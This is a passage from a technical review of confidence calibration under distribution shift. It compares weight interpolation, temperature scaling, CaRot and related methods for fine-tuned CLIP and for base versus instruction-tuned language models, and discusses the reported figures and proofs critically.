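Oh and colleagues directly tested whether interpolation restores calibration. They interpolated between zero-shot CLIP, with a ViT-B/16 encoder, and versions of it fine-tuned with three of the recipes described earlier. They did not apply temperature scaling to either model.

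| Fine-tuning recipe | Average ECE under shift, before → after | Average accuracy under shift, before → after | ImageNet ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2186 → 0.1209 | 57.50% → 62.36% | 0.0884 → 0.0714 |
| LP-FT | 0.1468 → 0.1395 | 59.92% → 61.63% | 0.0505 → 0.0510 |
| FLYP | 0.1836 → 0.1530 | 59.40% → 63.42% | 0.0635 → 0.0773 |

The zero-shot model's average ECE under shift is 0.0736, so interpolation removed about two thirds of the calibration error that plain fine-tuning had added. It removed a little over a quarter of the error that FLYP had added and a tenth of the error that LP-FT had added.

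After plain fine-tuning, ECE fell on all five shifted sets.

| Test set | Zero-shot ECE | Fine-tuned ECE | Interpolated ECE | Interpolated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.055 | 0.147 | 0.087 | 72.69% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.074 | 77.19% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.097 | 0.300 | 0.151 | 51.93% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.139 | 53.17% |
| ObjectNet | 0.078 | 0.275 | 0.153 | 56.83% |

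The interpolated model was also more accurate than the fine-tuned model on all of these sets, and more accurate than the zero-shot model on all but ImageNet-R. On ordinary ImageNet, its accuracy was 81.96%, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 81.53%. Interpolation therefore improves both accuracy and calibration for anyone who has already fine-tuned CLIP in the plain way, with no extra training or inference compute. Someone who needs reliable confidence on unfamiliar images may still prefer the zero-shot model, although it is usually less accurate.

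Better accuracy explains part of the improvement in calibration. Interpolation after plain fine-tuning raised accuracy under shift by almost 5 percentage points. If the models were overconfident throughout, it also lowered mean confidence from about 0.79 to 0.74, and the two changes contributed about equally to the lower ECE.

The other recipes don't fit the argument about logits as well. On the same assumption, mean confidence under shift rose by about 0.01 for both LP-FT and FLYP, whereas the two-class example suggests it should fall. The higher accuracy is a real benefit, but ECE fell only because accuracy rose by more than confidence did. The assumption may not hold exactly, so the actual change in confidence could be a small rise or a small fall.

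Tu and colleagues also found that WiSE-FT only partly restored calibration. The four OpenAI models they evaluated had slightly more calibration error after WiSE-FT than the zero-shot models.

Interpolation may also make accuracy under shift less sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. After plain fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues' ViT-B/16 had an average accuracy under shift of 53.8%, and Oh and colleagues' had 57.5%. After interpolation, the figures were 63.0% and 62.4%. It is doubtful that calibration also becomes less sensitive to these details, because the ECEs after interpolation in Oh and colleagues' results still range from 0.12 to 0.15.

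### Choosing the mixture

Oh and colleagues write that, for each recipe, they chose the $\alpha$ with the lowest ECE on ImageNet. The options included $\alpha = 1$, which is the fine-tuned model, so interpolation should never have raised this ECE. But in their results it rose from 0.0635 to 0.0773 for FLYP, and rose by only 0.0005 for LP-FT.

The same problem appears at the other end of the range, $\alpha = 0$, where the zero-shot model's ImageNet ECE of 0.0570 is lower than the interpolated results for both plain fine-tuning and FLYP. If the rule had allowed $\alpha = 0$, it would have selected the zero-shot model in both cases. The team may have tried only a few intermediate values, or chosen $\alpha$ on different images from those used for the final results. Either would explain the figures, but the FLYP result in particular is weak evidence about the lowest ECE that interpolation can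 achieve.

The rule may also explain why interpolation did so little for LP-FT. LP-FT already had a lower ImageNet ECE than the zero-shot model, so the $\alpha$ with the lowest ECE was probably close to 1, where interpolation hardly changes the fine-tuned model. The small changes in ImageNet accuracy and ECE are consistent with this. A smaller $\alpha$ might have restored more calibration under shift.

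The amount of calibration that interpolation restores depends on $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 after plain fine-tuning, the average ECE under shift has to go from the fine-tuned model's 0.2186 to the zero-shot model's 0.0736. ECE normally changes gradually, so some mixture should have almost any value in between, including one close to the zero-shot model's. How much accuracy that mixture keeps is more important, and a result for a single $\alpha$ can't show this. A curve of accuracy and ECE across the whole range would be more informative.

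In-distribution data are also a poor basis for choosing the mixture to use on shifted data. When Kumar and colleagues averaged model outputs in the proportions that maximised in-distribution accuracy, the average accuracy under shift was 72.1%, compared with 73.1% for equal proportions without calibration. The fine-tuned model is usually more accurate on in-distribution images, so tuning the proportions on those images tends to give it too much weight for shifted ones. A practitioner without labelled shifted images is probably better off with $\alpha = 0.5$, or a lower value if reliable confidence matters more than a few points of in-distribution accuracy.

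## Temperature scaling and calibration-preserving fine-tuning compared with interpolation

Temperature scaling and some newer fine-tuning methods can also reduce a fine-tuned model's overconfidence. On the ImageNet shifts, temperature scaling lowers calibration error about as much as weight interpolation does, and sometimes more. But it can't change which class the model predicts, so unlike interpolation, it doesn't improve accuracy.

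### One fitted number

Oh and colleagues chose a temperature for each of their fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models based on ECE on ImageNet, then applied it to the five ImageNet shifts. The table gives averages over those five shifts.

| Fine-tuning recipe | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, interpolated | ECE, temperature-scaled | Accuracy, uncorrected or temperature-scaled | Accuracy, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
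| Plain | 0.2186 | 0.1209 | 0.1259 | 57.50% | 62.36% |
| LP-FT | 0.1468 | 0.1395 | 0.0979 | 59.92% | 61.63% |
| FLYP | 0.1836 | 0.1530 | 0.1217 | 59.40% | 63.42% |

Temperature scaling and interpolation are practically equal after plain fine-tuning, but temperature scaling is clearly better after LP-FT and FLYP. Neither brings ECE down to the zero-shot model's 0.0736. On ordinary ImageNet, temperature scaling lowers ECE after plain fine-tuning from 0.0884 to 0.0463, and interpolation lowers it to 0.0714.

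After plain fine-tuning, temperature scaling and interpolation reach similar ECEs in different ways. If the models were overconfident throughout, temperature scaling lowered mean confidence under shift from 0.79 to 0.70, while interpolation lowered it only to 0.74. Interpolation also raised accuracy from 0.575 to 0.62, which temperature scaling left unchanged. The interpolated model is still too confident, so fitting a temperature after interpolating should give a lower ECE than either method alone. Oh and colleagues don't report that combination.

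Interpolation gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on the two hardest sets for the plain model, with 0.151 against 0.180 on ImageNet-A and 0.153 against 0.182 on ObjectNet. On the same assumption, the interpolated model was more confident than the temperature-scaled one on both sets, and its ECE was lower only because it was right more often.

The comparison is slightly unfair to interpolation, since a smaller α might have done better after LP-FT. The FLYP result is also less certain than the other two, because the paper reports identical temperature-scaled figures for FLYP and the zero-shot model. These figures are close to those for plain fine-tuning, so they probably belong to FLYP and were copied into the zero-shot row by mistake.

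### When a temperature carries over

The earlier two-class fine-tuning example also shows why a temperature fitted on ImageNet helps on sketches. After fine-tuning, the classifier had a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85 on images from the original source, and a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.60 on shifted images. A temperature of 1.70 lowers the first confidence to 0.85, which matches the accuracy, and the second to 0.76. Confidence on shifted images then exceeds accuracy by 0.16 instead of 0.28. Some overconfidence remains because the temperature removes only the excess that was already present on the original data.

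A model that is already calibrated on the original data therefore gains little from temperature scaling. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean satellite images, where their linear probes already had low ECE. Under medium-severity cloud, scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the Earth-observation encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose encoders. They never fine-tuned the encoders, so these results don't conflict with the CLIP results.

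Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration under shift. It raised the average ECE under shift of Lipsum-FT, the best calibrated of the earlier recipes, from 0.0914 to 0.0998. Hekler and colleagues likewise found that recalibrating on clean images could leave a network worse calibrated under severe shift than not recalibrating.

### CaRot

Oh and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method of their own, CaRot (calibrated robust fine-tuning). It trains both of CLIP's encoders with FLYP's contrastive loss and adds two terms:

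$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda_O\,\lVert W^\top W - I\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_D\,L_{\text{distillation}}.$$

$W$, the last matrix in the image encoder, maps an image's features into the space that images and text share. The orthogonality term pushes the columns of $W$ towards being perpendicular and of length 1, so that the final features duplicate each other less.

The distillation term compares the model with a teacher, a second copy of CLIP that changes more slowly. For each batch, both copies compute how probable each caption is for each image, and each image for each caption, and the term penalises differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the teacher gives a picture of a husky some probability of matching "wolf", training pushes the model's probability for "husky" less strongly towards 1. Label smoothing also softens the targets, but by the same amount for every image.

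The teacher never trains on the labels directly. Its weights $\psi$ start at CLIP's pretrained weights and follow the model's weights $\theta$ through the update $\psi \leftarrow \mu\psi + (1-\mu)\theta$. With a constant $\mu$, the teacher's weights after $t$ updates are

$$\psi_t = \mu^t\,\theta_0 + (1-\mu)\sum_{j=1}^{t}\mu^{t-j}\,\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_j$ the model at update $j$. The teacher is therefore itself a weight average, much like an interpolated model in the early part of training. Oh and colleagues update it every 500 steps, with $\mu$ rising to 0.9, over about 25,000 steps. The pretrained weights make up at most 35% of the teacher after 10 updates and less than 1% after all 50. CaRot thus uses weight averaging to guide training, whereas WiSE-FT keeps a fixed share of the pretrained weights in the final model.

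On the ViT-B/16, CaRot averaged 62.55% accuracy and an ECE of 0.0791 across the five shifts. Its ECE was close to the zero-shot model's, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. On ordinary ImageNet, it reached 83.13% accuracy and an ECE of 0.0470. On the larger ViT-L/14, CaRot raised accuracy under shift from the zero-shot model's 70.93% to 74.13%, while ECE was almost unchanged, going from 0.0711 to 0.0737. CaRot was only partly successful on the ResNet-50. Its ECE under shift was 0.1714, lower than FLYP's 0.2127 but still far above the zero-shot model's 0.0955, and accuracy barely changed.

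CaRot's main advantage over interpolation is calibration. Interpolating the plainly fine-tuned ViT-B/16 gave nearly the same accuracy under shift as CaRot but a clearly higher ECE. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also lists a similar accuracy for WiSE-FT, 64.4% on four of the five shifts (all but ObjectNet), using figures from the original WiSE-FT paper. CaRot's average on the same four is 64.0%. Interpolating CaRot itself with the zero-shot model raised its accuracy on the five shifts to 63.81% and left its ECE at 0.0791.

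### The theorem behind it

Oh and colleagues designed CaRot around a theorem for two-class problems. Let $h$ be a classifier that computes a probability from $d$ features, and let $\varepsilon(h)$ be the average squared difference between its output and that of an ideal calibrated predictor. With high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_{\text{in-distribution}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling error}.$$

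The calibration error on shifted data is at most the measured error on in-distribution data plus three terms. The first depends on $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after rescaling each feature to mean 0 and variance 1. The second, $\Delta$, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier could achieve on both kinds of data. The third is the sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The same upper bound applies to the squared classification error plus a measure of how close the predictions are to 0 or 1.

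For example, if two features have correlation $\rho$, then $\sigma_{\min} = 1 - |\rho|$, which is near zero when one feature almost copies the other. The training data then contain few examples in which the two features differ much, so they barely constrain the classifier's output on such inputs, which may be common in shifted data.

However, the theorem gives no useful numerical guarantee. After the rescaling, the singular values average exactly 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1, and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$, the number of features, which is in the hundreds for CLIP. The left-hand side is an average squared difference between probabilities and can't exceed 1, so every classifier satisfies the bound, however badly calibrated. Oh and colleagues concede that the bound looks loose and rely on their experiments to support it.

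The assumptions fit real networks poorly too:

- Each feature has the same distribution on both kinds of data, and only the combinations of features change. This is doubtful for ImageNet-Sketch, since black-and-white drawings should change any feature that responds to colour.
- Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution. Oh and colleagues point to theory about infinitely wide networks, but finite ones needn't behave this way.
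- The predicted probability is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. The logit of a linear head has this form, but the probability loses it in the softmax.
- The relation between images and labels stays the same, and the error is larger under shift than in-distribution. Both are reasonable for the ImageNet shifts.

One step of the proof also wrongly applies the triangle inequality to squared differences. For three classifiers that always output 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, the squared difference between the first and last is 1, but the squared differences between consecutive classifiers add up to only 0.5. Extra factors of 2 would fix the step, and the inequality holds trivially anyway.

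The quantity in the theorem could still be useful, but Oh and colleagues' experiment apparently measured something else. They trained 111 small networks on synthetic two-class data and reported singular values between 2.1 and 6.6, which are impossible for features rescaled as the theorem requires. Shifted error correlated strongly with a combination of in-distribution ECE and the reported $1/\sigma_{\min}$. The best network's ECE under shift was 0.248 with neither the orthogonality term nor the distillation term, 0.178 with orthogonality alone, 0.172 with distillation alone, and 0.160 with both.

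### Which part of CaRot improves calibration

The ablation on CLIP is a better test because it adds the terms one at a time to the model the method is meant for. Its figures are averages over the five shifts.

| Training loss | Extra terms | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 57.50% | 0.2186 |
| Cross-entropy | Orthogonality | 59.10% | 0.2051 |
| Cross-entropy | Distillation | 60.73% | 0.1698 |
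| Cross-entropy | Both | 60.11% | 0.1762 |
| Contrastive | None | 59.40% | 0.1836 |
| Contrastive | Orthogonality | 59.51% | 0.1803 |
| Contrastive | Distillation | 62.28% | 0.0772 |
| Contrastive | Both (CaRot) | 62.55% | 0.0791 |

With the contrastive loss, distillation lowers ECE from 0.1836 to 0.0772. Adding the orthogonality term raises it to 0.0791, a difference too small to mean much without repeated runs. This singular-value term therefore doesn't explain CaRot's calibration. ECE stayed between 0.078 and 0.080 as the term's strength varied from 0.1 to 1.0. Oh and colleagues also tried penalising a small $\sigma_{\min}$ directly, which gave an ECE of 0.0770, about the same as distillation alone.

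Distillation lowers ECE by more than twice as much with the contrastive loss as with cross-entropy, but the ablation doesn't show why. Higher accuracy accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.106 reduction, so most of it must come from lower confidence. Label smoothing in place of distillation lowered ECE only to 0.126, so softening every target equally is a poor substitute.

### CaRot after temperature scaling

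Temperature scaling raised CaRot's average ECE under shift from 0.0791 to 0.0931. ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.152 on ImageNet-A and from 0.108 to 0.137 on ObjectNet, but fell on ordinary ImageNet and ImageNet-R. This is probably because CaRot is underconfident on ImageNet, so the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence on every dataset, which improves calibration on the easier images but worsens it on the harder ones.

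Results for different distillation strengths fit this explanation. Doubling $\lambda_D$ from 1.0 to 2.0 raised ECE on ImageNet from 0.039 to 0.063 and on ImageNet-R from 0.041 to 0.079, but lowered it on ImageNet-A from 0.164 to 0.103 and on ObjectNet from 0.148 to 0.083. This pattern would appear if stronger distillation lowered confidence on every set. Part of CaRot's low ECE under shift therefore comes from underconfidence that offsets the overconfidence caused by the shift, as in the newer ImageNet networks.

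Fitting a temperature on ImageNet for each model removes most of CaRot's calibration lead over LP-FT, reducing the gap in ECE from 0.068 to 0.005. After scaling, ECE is 0.0931 for CaRot, 0.0979 for LP-FT and 0.0998 for Lipsum-FT. CaRot keeps its 2.6-point lead in accuracy.

Oh and colleagues would have reported a less impressive figure if they had set $\lambda_D$ to 1.0, which gave the lowest ImageNet ECE but an ECE of 0.0997 under shift. They chose 1.5 for its effect on $\sigma_{\min}$, which the ablation gives little reason to care about. This doesn't make CaRot a bad choice, since a user can leave its confidence uncorrected and accept a slightly higher ECE on ImageNet. But a practitioner who has already fine-tuned with LP-FT can get most of the same calibration benefit by fitting a single temperature.

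### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

If some underconfidence on familiar images helps under shift, temperature scaling can produce it too. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this by adding images from Textures, a collection of photographs of surfaces and patterns, to the ordinary calibration images. Since the textures belong to none of the task's classes, they labelled each one with equal probability for every class. They then fitted one temperature to the combined set. About one texture for every ten ordinary images gave a good balance on most datasets.

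The equal labels favour a higher temperature. In the two-class example, suppose the classifier is as confident about the textures as about familiar images. The best confidence $p$ on the combined set satisfies

$$(p - 0.85) + 0.1\,(p - 0.5) = 0,$$

so $p$ is 0.82 instead of 0.85, which takes a temperature of 1.96. Confidence on the shifted images falls from 0.76 to 0.73. The gap there shrinks from +0.16 to +0.13, but the classifier is now underconfident by 0.03 on the data it was calibrated for.

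Across eight tasks, the added textures improved calibration under shift for both models trained from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained encoders, but often made it worse in-distribution. For the fine-tuned encoders, temperature scaling with textures gave the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. This combination matched a more complicated method that computes a separate temperature for each image.

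The textures helped even on tasks with medical scans, which look nothing like textures. This suggests that they work mainly by lowering confidence, not by teaching the calibrator what shifted images look like. If so, the benefit should depend on how severe the shift is, and the extra reduction in confidence may be unnecessary when the shift is mild.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that, after recalibration, no special training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. This fits the CLIP results, where much of CaRot's calibration advantage disappears once the other models have a fitted temperature. The agreement is indirect because their study did not test CaRot or weight interpolation.

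### Calibrating before or after averaging outputs

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles by averaging the outputs of three of their trained models, chosen at random. With every calibration method, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than fitting one to the average, although fitting one to the average gave better in-distribution calibration on five tasks.

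Underconfidence probably explains this as well, since averaging calibrated models tends to leave the ensemble underconfident on familiar data. Fitting a temperature afterwards removes that underconfidence, and with it the protection against shift. Textures had helped single models but often made ensembles worse, both under shift and in-distribution, possibly because they further lower confidence that averaging has already reduced.

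The best results in the study came from ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained encoders, each calibrated separately with ordinary temperature scaling. Weight interpolation would take less compute at prediction time, but it can't replace such an ensemble because most of the models have different architectures.

### Using the zero-shot model to set the temperature

A single temperature treats every image alike. Lv and colleagues instead use the original CLIP to decide how much to correct each prediction of a prompt-tuned model. For each image, their method (Shift-Aware Calibration) computes the average absolute difference $z$ between the two models' scores and multiplies the tuned model's logits by

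$$\gamma = 1.1\,e^{-15z}.$$

A difference of 0.02 gives a $\gamma$ of 0.81, equivalent to a temperature of 1.23. When the difference is below about 0.006, $\gamma$ is above 1 and raises confidence. Like interpolation, the method uses the zero-shot model, but it leaves the predicted class unchanged and must run both models on every image.

Average ECE across five prompt-tuning methods fell from 0.042 to 0.033 under changes of image style, without any labels from the new data. It fell less on entirely different datasets, from 0.043 to 0.040. These models started out fairly well calibrated. On the classes used for tuning, a temperature fitted with labels did better for two of the five methods and slightly worse for the other three.

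Adjusting confidence separately for each image is not reliably better than using one temperature for all images. Roschewitz and colleagues tried Density-Aware Calibration, which adjusts confidence by how far an image's features lie from those of known images. It helped considerably on mammograms, had little effect on many other tasks, and made some calibrators worse on tissue slides.

Lv and colleagues' fixed constants may also suit prompt tuning better than full fine-tuning, which can change the scores much more. A difference of 0.2, ten times the one in the example, would give a temperature of 18 and leave the model with almost no confidence in any class. Lv and colleagues did not test fully fine-tuned models or compare their method with WiSE-FT.

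## The same questions in language models

Language models behave much like CLIP. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, fine-tuning usually makes them overconfident, and interpolating the weights restores part of the lost calibration. But the evidence on distribution shift is weaker than for images, because many tests of recent models have no in-distribution data to compare with.

### How a language model classifies

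BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are widely used text encoders. They are pretrained to fill in words hidden from a text. To build a classifier, a practitioner adds a head that turns the encoder's features into one logit per class, then fine-tunes the encoder and head on labelled examples. Unlike zero-shot CLIP, the model can't do the task before fine-tuning, because the new head starts from random weights.

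Generative models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so they can answer a multiple-choice question without a new head. The user writes out the question, the options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:", then reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose these are 0.42, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.02, with the other 0.30 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing each by their sum of 0.70 gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, so the model predicts A with a confidence of 0.60. The base model, which has had only pretraining, can be tested the same way, so it is the counterpart of the zero-shot model.

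### Fine-tuned encoders

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared BERT and RoBERTa with two smaller networks, DA and ESIM. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on that dataset and on a second one for the same task:

- For entailment (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), they trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing.
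- For paraphrase detection, they trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora and tested on pairs of tweets from TwitterPPDB.
- For choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, they trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG, an adversarial dataset designed to challenge pretrained models.

The table gives accuracy and ECE on the second dataset, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
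|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 57.1%, 0.088 | 83.4%, 0.098 | 32.5%, 0.404 |
| ESIM | 60.9%, 0.128 | 84.0%, 0.084 | 32.1%, 0.196 |
| BERT | 73.5%, 0.070 | 87.6%, 0.085 | 34.5%, 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 78.8%, 0.036 | 86.7%, 0.096 | 41.7%, 0.119 |

The pretrained models were better calibrated on MNLI and HellaSWAG but not on the tweets. On MNLI, higher accuracy accounts for the whole improvement. Assuming both models were overconfident throughout, RoBERTa's mean confidence was about 0.82 and ESIM's 0.74, but RoBERTa was right much more often. HellaSWAG is better evidence that pretraining can also lower confidence where accuracy is low. BERT was only slightly more accurate than ESIM there, but on the same assumption its mean confidence was 0.47 and ESIM's was 0.52.

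The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers with 110 million parameters, while ESIM and DA are older designs with 4 million and fewer than 400,000 parameters, respectively. ESIM and DA also start from pretrained word vectors, so they have some pretraining too.

As with images, a temperature fitted on in-distribution data was often too low for shifted data. RoBERTa's best temperature was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG, and using the SWAG temperature on HellaSWAG lowered ECE only from 0.119 to 0.112. Label smoothing lowered the HellaSWAG ECE to 0.021 but raised the SWAG ECE from 0.018 to 0.088, the same trade-off that underconfidence produces in image classifiers.

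### Preserving the pretrained features

In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) asked whether fine-tuning destroys the encoder's existing calibration. They first tested RoBERTa on its pretraining task, predicting hidden words. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was 0.039 on Wikipedia text and between 0.027 and 0.075 on six other datasets. Hiding half the words raised these figures only modestly.

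They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Quora questions. Throughout training, its mean confidence rose on the Quora questions, the tweets, and Wikipedia passages unrelated to the task. It was close to 1 on the Wikipedia passages after three epochs. This shows how little the model's confidence depended on whether the input was familiar, though it isn't miscalibration in the usual sense because those passages have no right answer.

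He et al. compared several ways of keeping the model close to its pretrained state. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the attention layers. Mixout randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values at each training step. Joint training trains the model to classify while continuing to train it on the hidden-word task, with Wikipedia text as input and the original model's predictions as targets. The table gives ECE on the shifted datasets.

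| Fine-tuning method | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| Adapters | 0.020 | 0.098 | 0.111 |
| LoRA | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.044 |
| Penalty on distance from pretrained weights | 0.009 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Mixout | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.075 |
| Joint training | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| Mixup | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.019 |

Most of these methods beat full fine-tuning, although adapters did worse on HellaSWAG. Joint training reduced the ECE on tweets to 0.013 with no loss of accuracy there, which supports the idea that preserving pretrained features helps. But Mixup, which blends training examples and isn't designed to preserve those features, did about as well overall, though its figures come from an earlier paper. Preserving the features is therefore one way to limit overconfidence, but it isn't necessary.

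Some of the gains may also come from underconfidence. LoRA halved the ECE on HellaSWAG, but on SWAG, the training source, it raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.051 and lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 80.0%.

### What pretraining and later training reward

Generative language models are pretrained with the same kind of loss as image classifiers, in this case the negative log-likelihood of the right token. Suppose that, after a certain kind of question, the answer is A in 70% of cases and B in the rest, and that the model can't tell the cases apart. As in the two-class fine-tuning example, the average loss is lowest when the probability $p$ that the model gives to A is 0.7. Image classifiers become overconfident during fine-tuning because they see the same images many times. Pretraining usually passes over most of its text only once or a few times, so the difference between training and test accuracy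 stays small. But the model learns frequencies in the text, so if most pages on a subject repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts those pages perfectly will be confidently wrong about the subject.

Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and hold conversations. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. This uses the pretraining loss on a much smaller dataset, so it can cause overconfidence in the same way as fine-tuning an image model. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people tend to prefer.

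Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, the expected reward is

$$R(p) = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. Raising $p$ from 0.70 to 0.95 raises the pretraining loss from 0.61 to 0.93, but it also raises the expected reward from 0.58 to 0.68. Reinforcement learning can thus favour certainty even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

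Developers often add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. The best odds of A over B are the original odds multiplied by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. If the original model was calibrated at 0.70 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the new probability is 0.95. A moderate penalty therefore limits the overconfidence but doesn't prevent it.

The rewards used in practice may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that the models used to score answers often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for those benchmarks have a reason to encourage guessing.

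### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The best-known example is GPT-4, which OpenAI's 2023 technical report described as well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and clearly less so after further training. More recent studies have repeated the comparison on open models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Instruction-tuned models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, so the team tested them with and without the template.

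| Average of six models | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the increase in ECE came from the training, not the template. But the chat format also affects the probability a model gives when users ask how likely an answer is to be right. On average, that probability was 0.16 higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn.

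(The paper says its ECE covers all four options, not just the predicted one, but the figures look like ordinary top-label results. A model that was certain of every answer and right 58.14% of the time, as the smaller Gemma was, would have a top-label ECE of 0.419 and a four-option ECE of about 0.21. The reported value is 0.421.)

The effect of instruction tuning on calibration varies across studies. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models at sorting users' requests by purpose. Tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.066 on this task, but raised it from 0.063 to 0.451 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) also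 reports lower ECE after tuning for Qwen3 models, with three ways of measuring confidence, whereas Sanz-Guerrero's team found higher ECE in the same family.

The direction of the result can therefore depend on the task and on how confidence is measured. Overconfidence after instruction tuning is well established on exam-style questions scored by the probabilities of the answer letters, but it doesn't hold for language models in general.

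### Interpolating base and instruction-tuned weights

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, applied the idea behind WiSE-FT to the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, mixing the base and instruction-tuned weights in steps of 0.1. Their main method interpolates along an arc, but linear interpolation gave nearly the same accuracy and ECE.

The table gives linear results for the base model, an equal mixture (α = 0.5) and the instruction-tuned model, in that order. Accuracy and ECE are for MMLU-Pro. The last column is the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length.

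| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 → 30.4 → 29.8 | 0.024 → 0.274 → 0.642 | 20.9 → 34.0 → 70.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 → 44.0 → 39.8 | 0.024 → 0.266 → 0.533 | 19.4 → 46.4 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 → 51.6 → 47.8 | 0.037 → 0.222 → 0.478 | 20.3 → 51.8 → 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 → 36.4 → 32.8 | 0.044 → 0.122 → 0.469 | 20.9 → 39.4 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 → 45.5 → 43.1 | 0.063 → 0.147 → 0.451 | 29.4 → 50.1 → 71.4 |

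The equal mixture was more accurate than either original model in every row, and it removed between half and four fifths of the calibration error that tuning had added, much as it did for CLIP after plain fine-tuning. The base models were still much better calibrated than the mixtures.

Interpolation lowered ECE mainly by lowering confidence. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the tuned Gemma-3-12B answered 34% of questions correctly with a mean confidence of about 0.93, assuming it was overconfident throughout. The equal mixture answered 35% correctly with a mean confidence of about 0.63. For CLIP, higher accuracy accounted for about half of the reduction in ECE.

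The best mixture depends on what the user needs. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaked near α = 0.5 for the larger Gemma models, at 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and at 0.9 for Qwen2.5-3B. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default, but the IFEval column shows that a model at this setting loses much of the instruction-following ability it gained from instruction tuning, which matters to someone who wants an assistant.

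A value of 0.9 is sometimes a better compromise. For Gemma-3-12B, the main method at 0.9 lowered ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.533 to 0.430 and left the IFEval score almost unchanged, at 76.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same value lowered ECE from 0.191 to 0.064 with no loss of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but the IFEval score dropped from 73.0% to 39.2%.

Mixing sometimes failed on the knowledge tests too. At α = 0.5, Gemma-3-4B scored 28.0% on GPQA, below both the base model (29.5%) and the tuned model (29.0%). Qwen2.5-3B had a higher ECE on GPQA at α = 0.9 (0.379) than with full instruction tuning (0.347). On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, no mixture of Gemma-3-12B quite matched the tuned model's accuracy of 63.3%.

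Interpolation also weakened the effects of safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at α = 0.9 and to 43.3 at 0.5. Every Qwen2.5-7B mixture scored slightly below its base model on this test, although Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which is already public.

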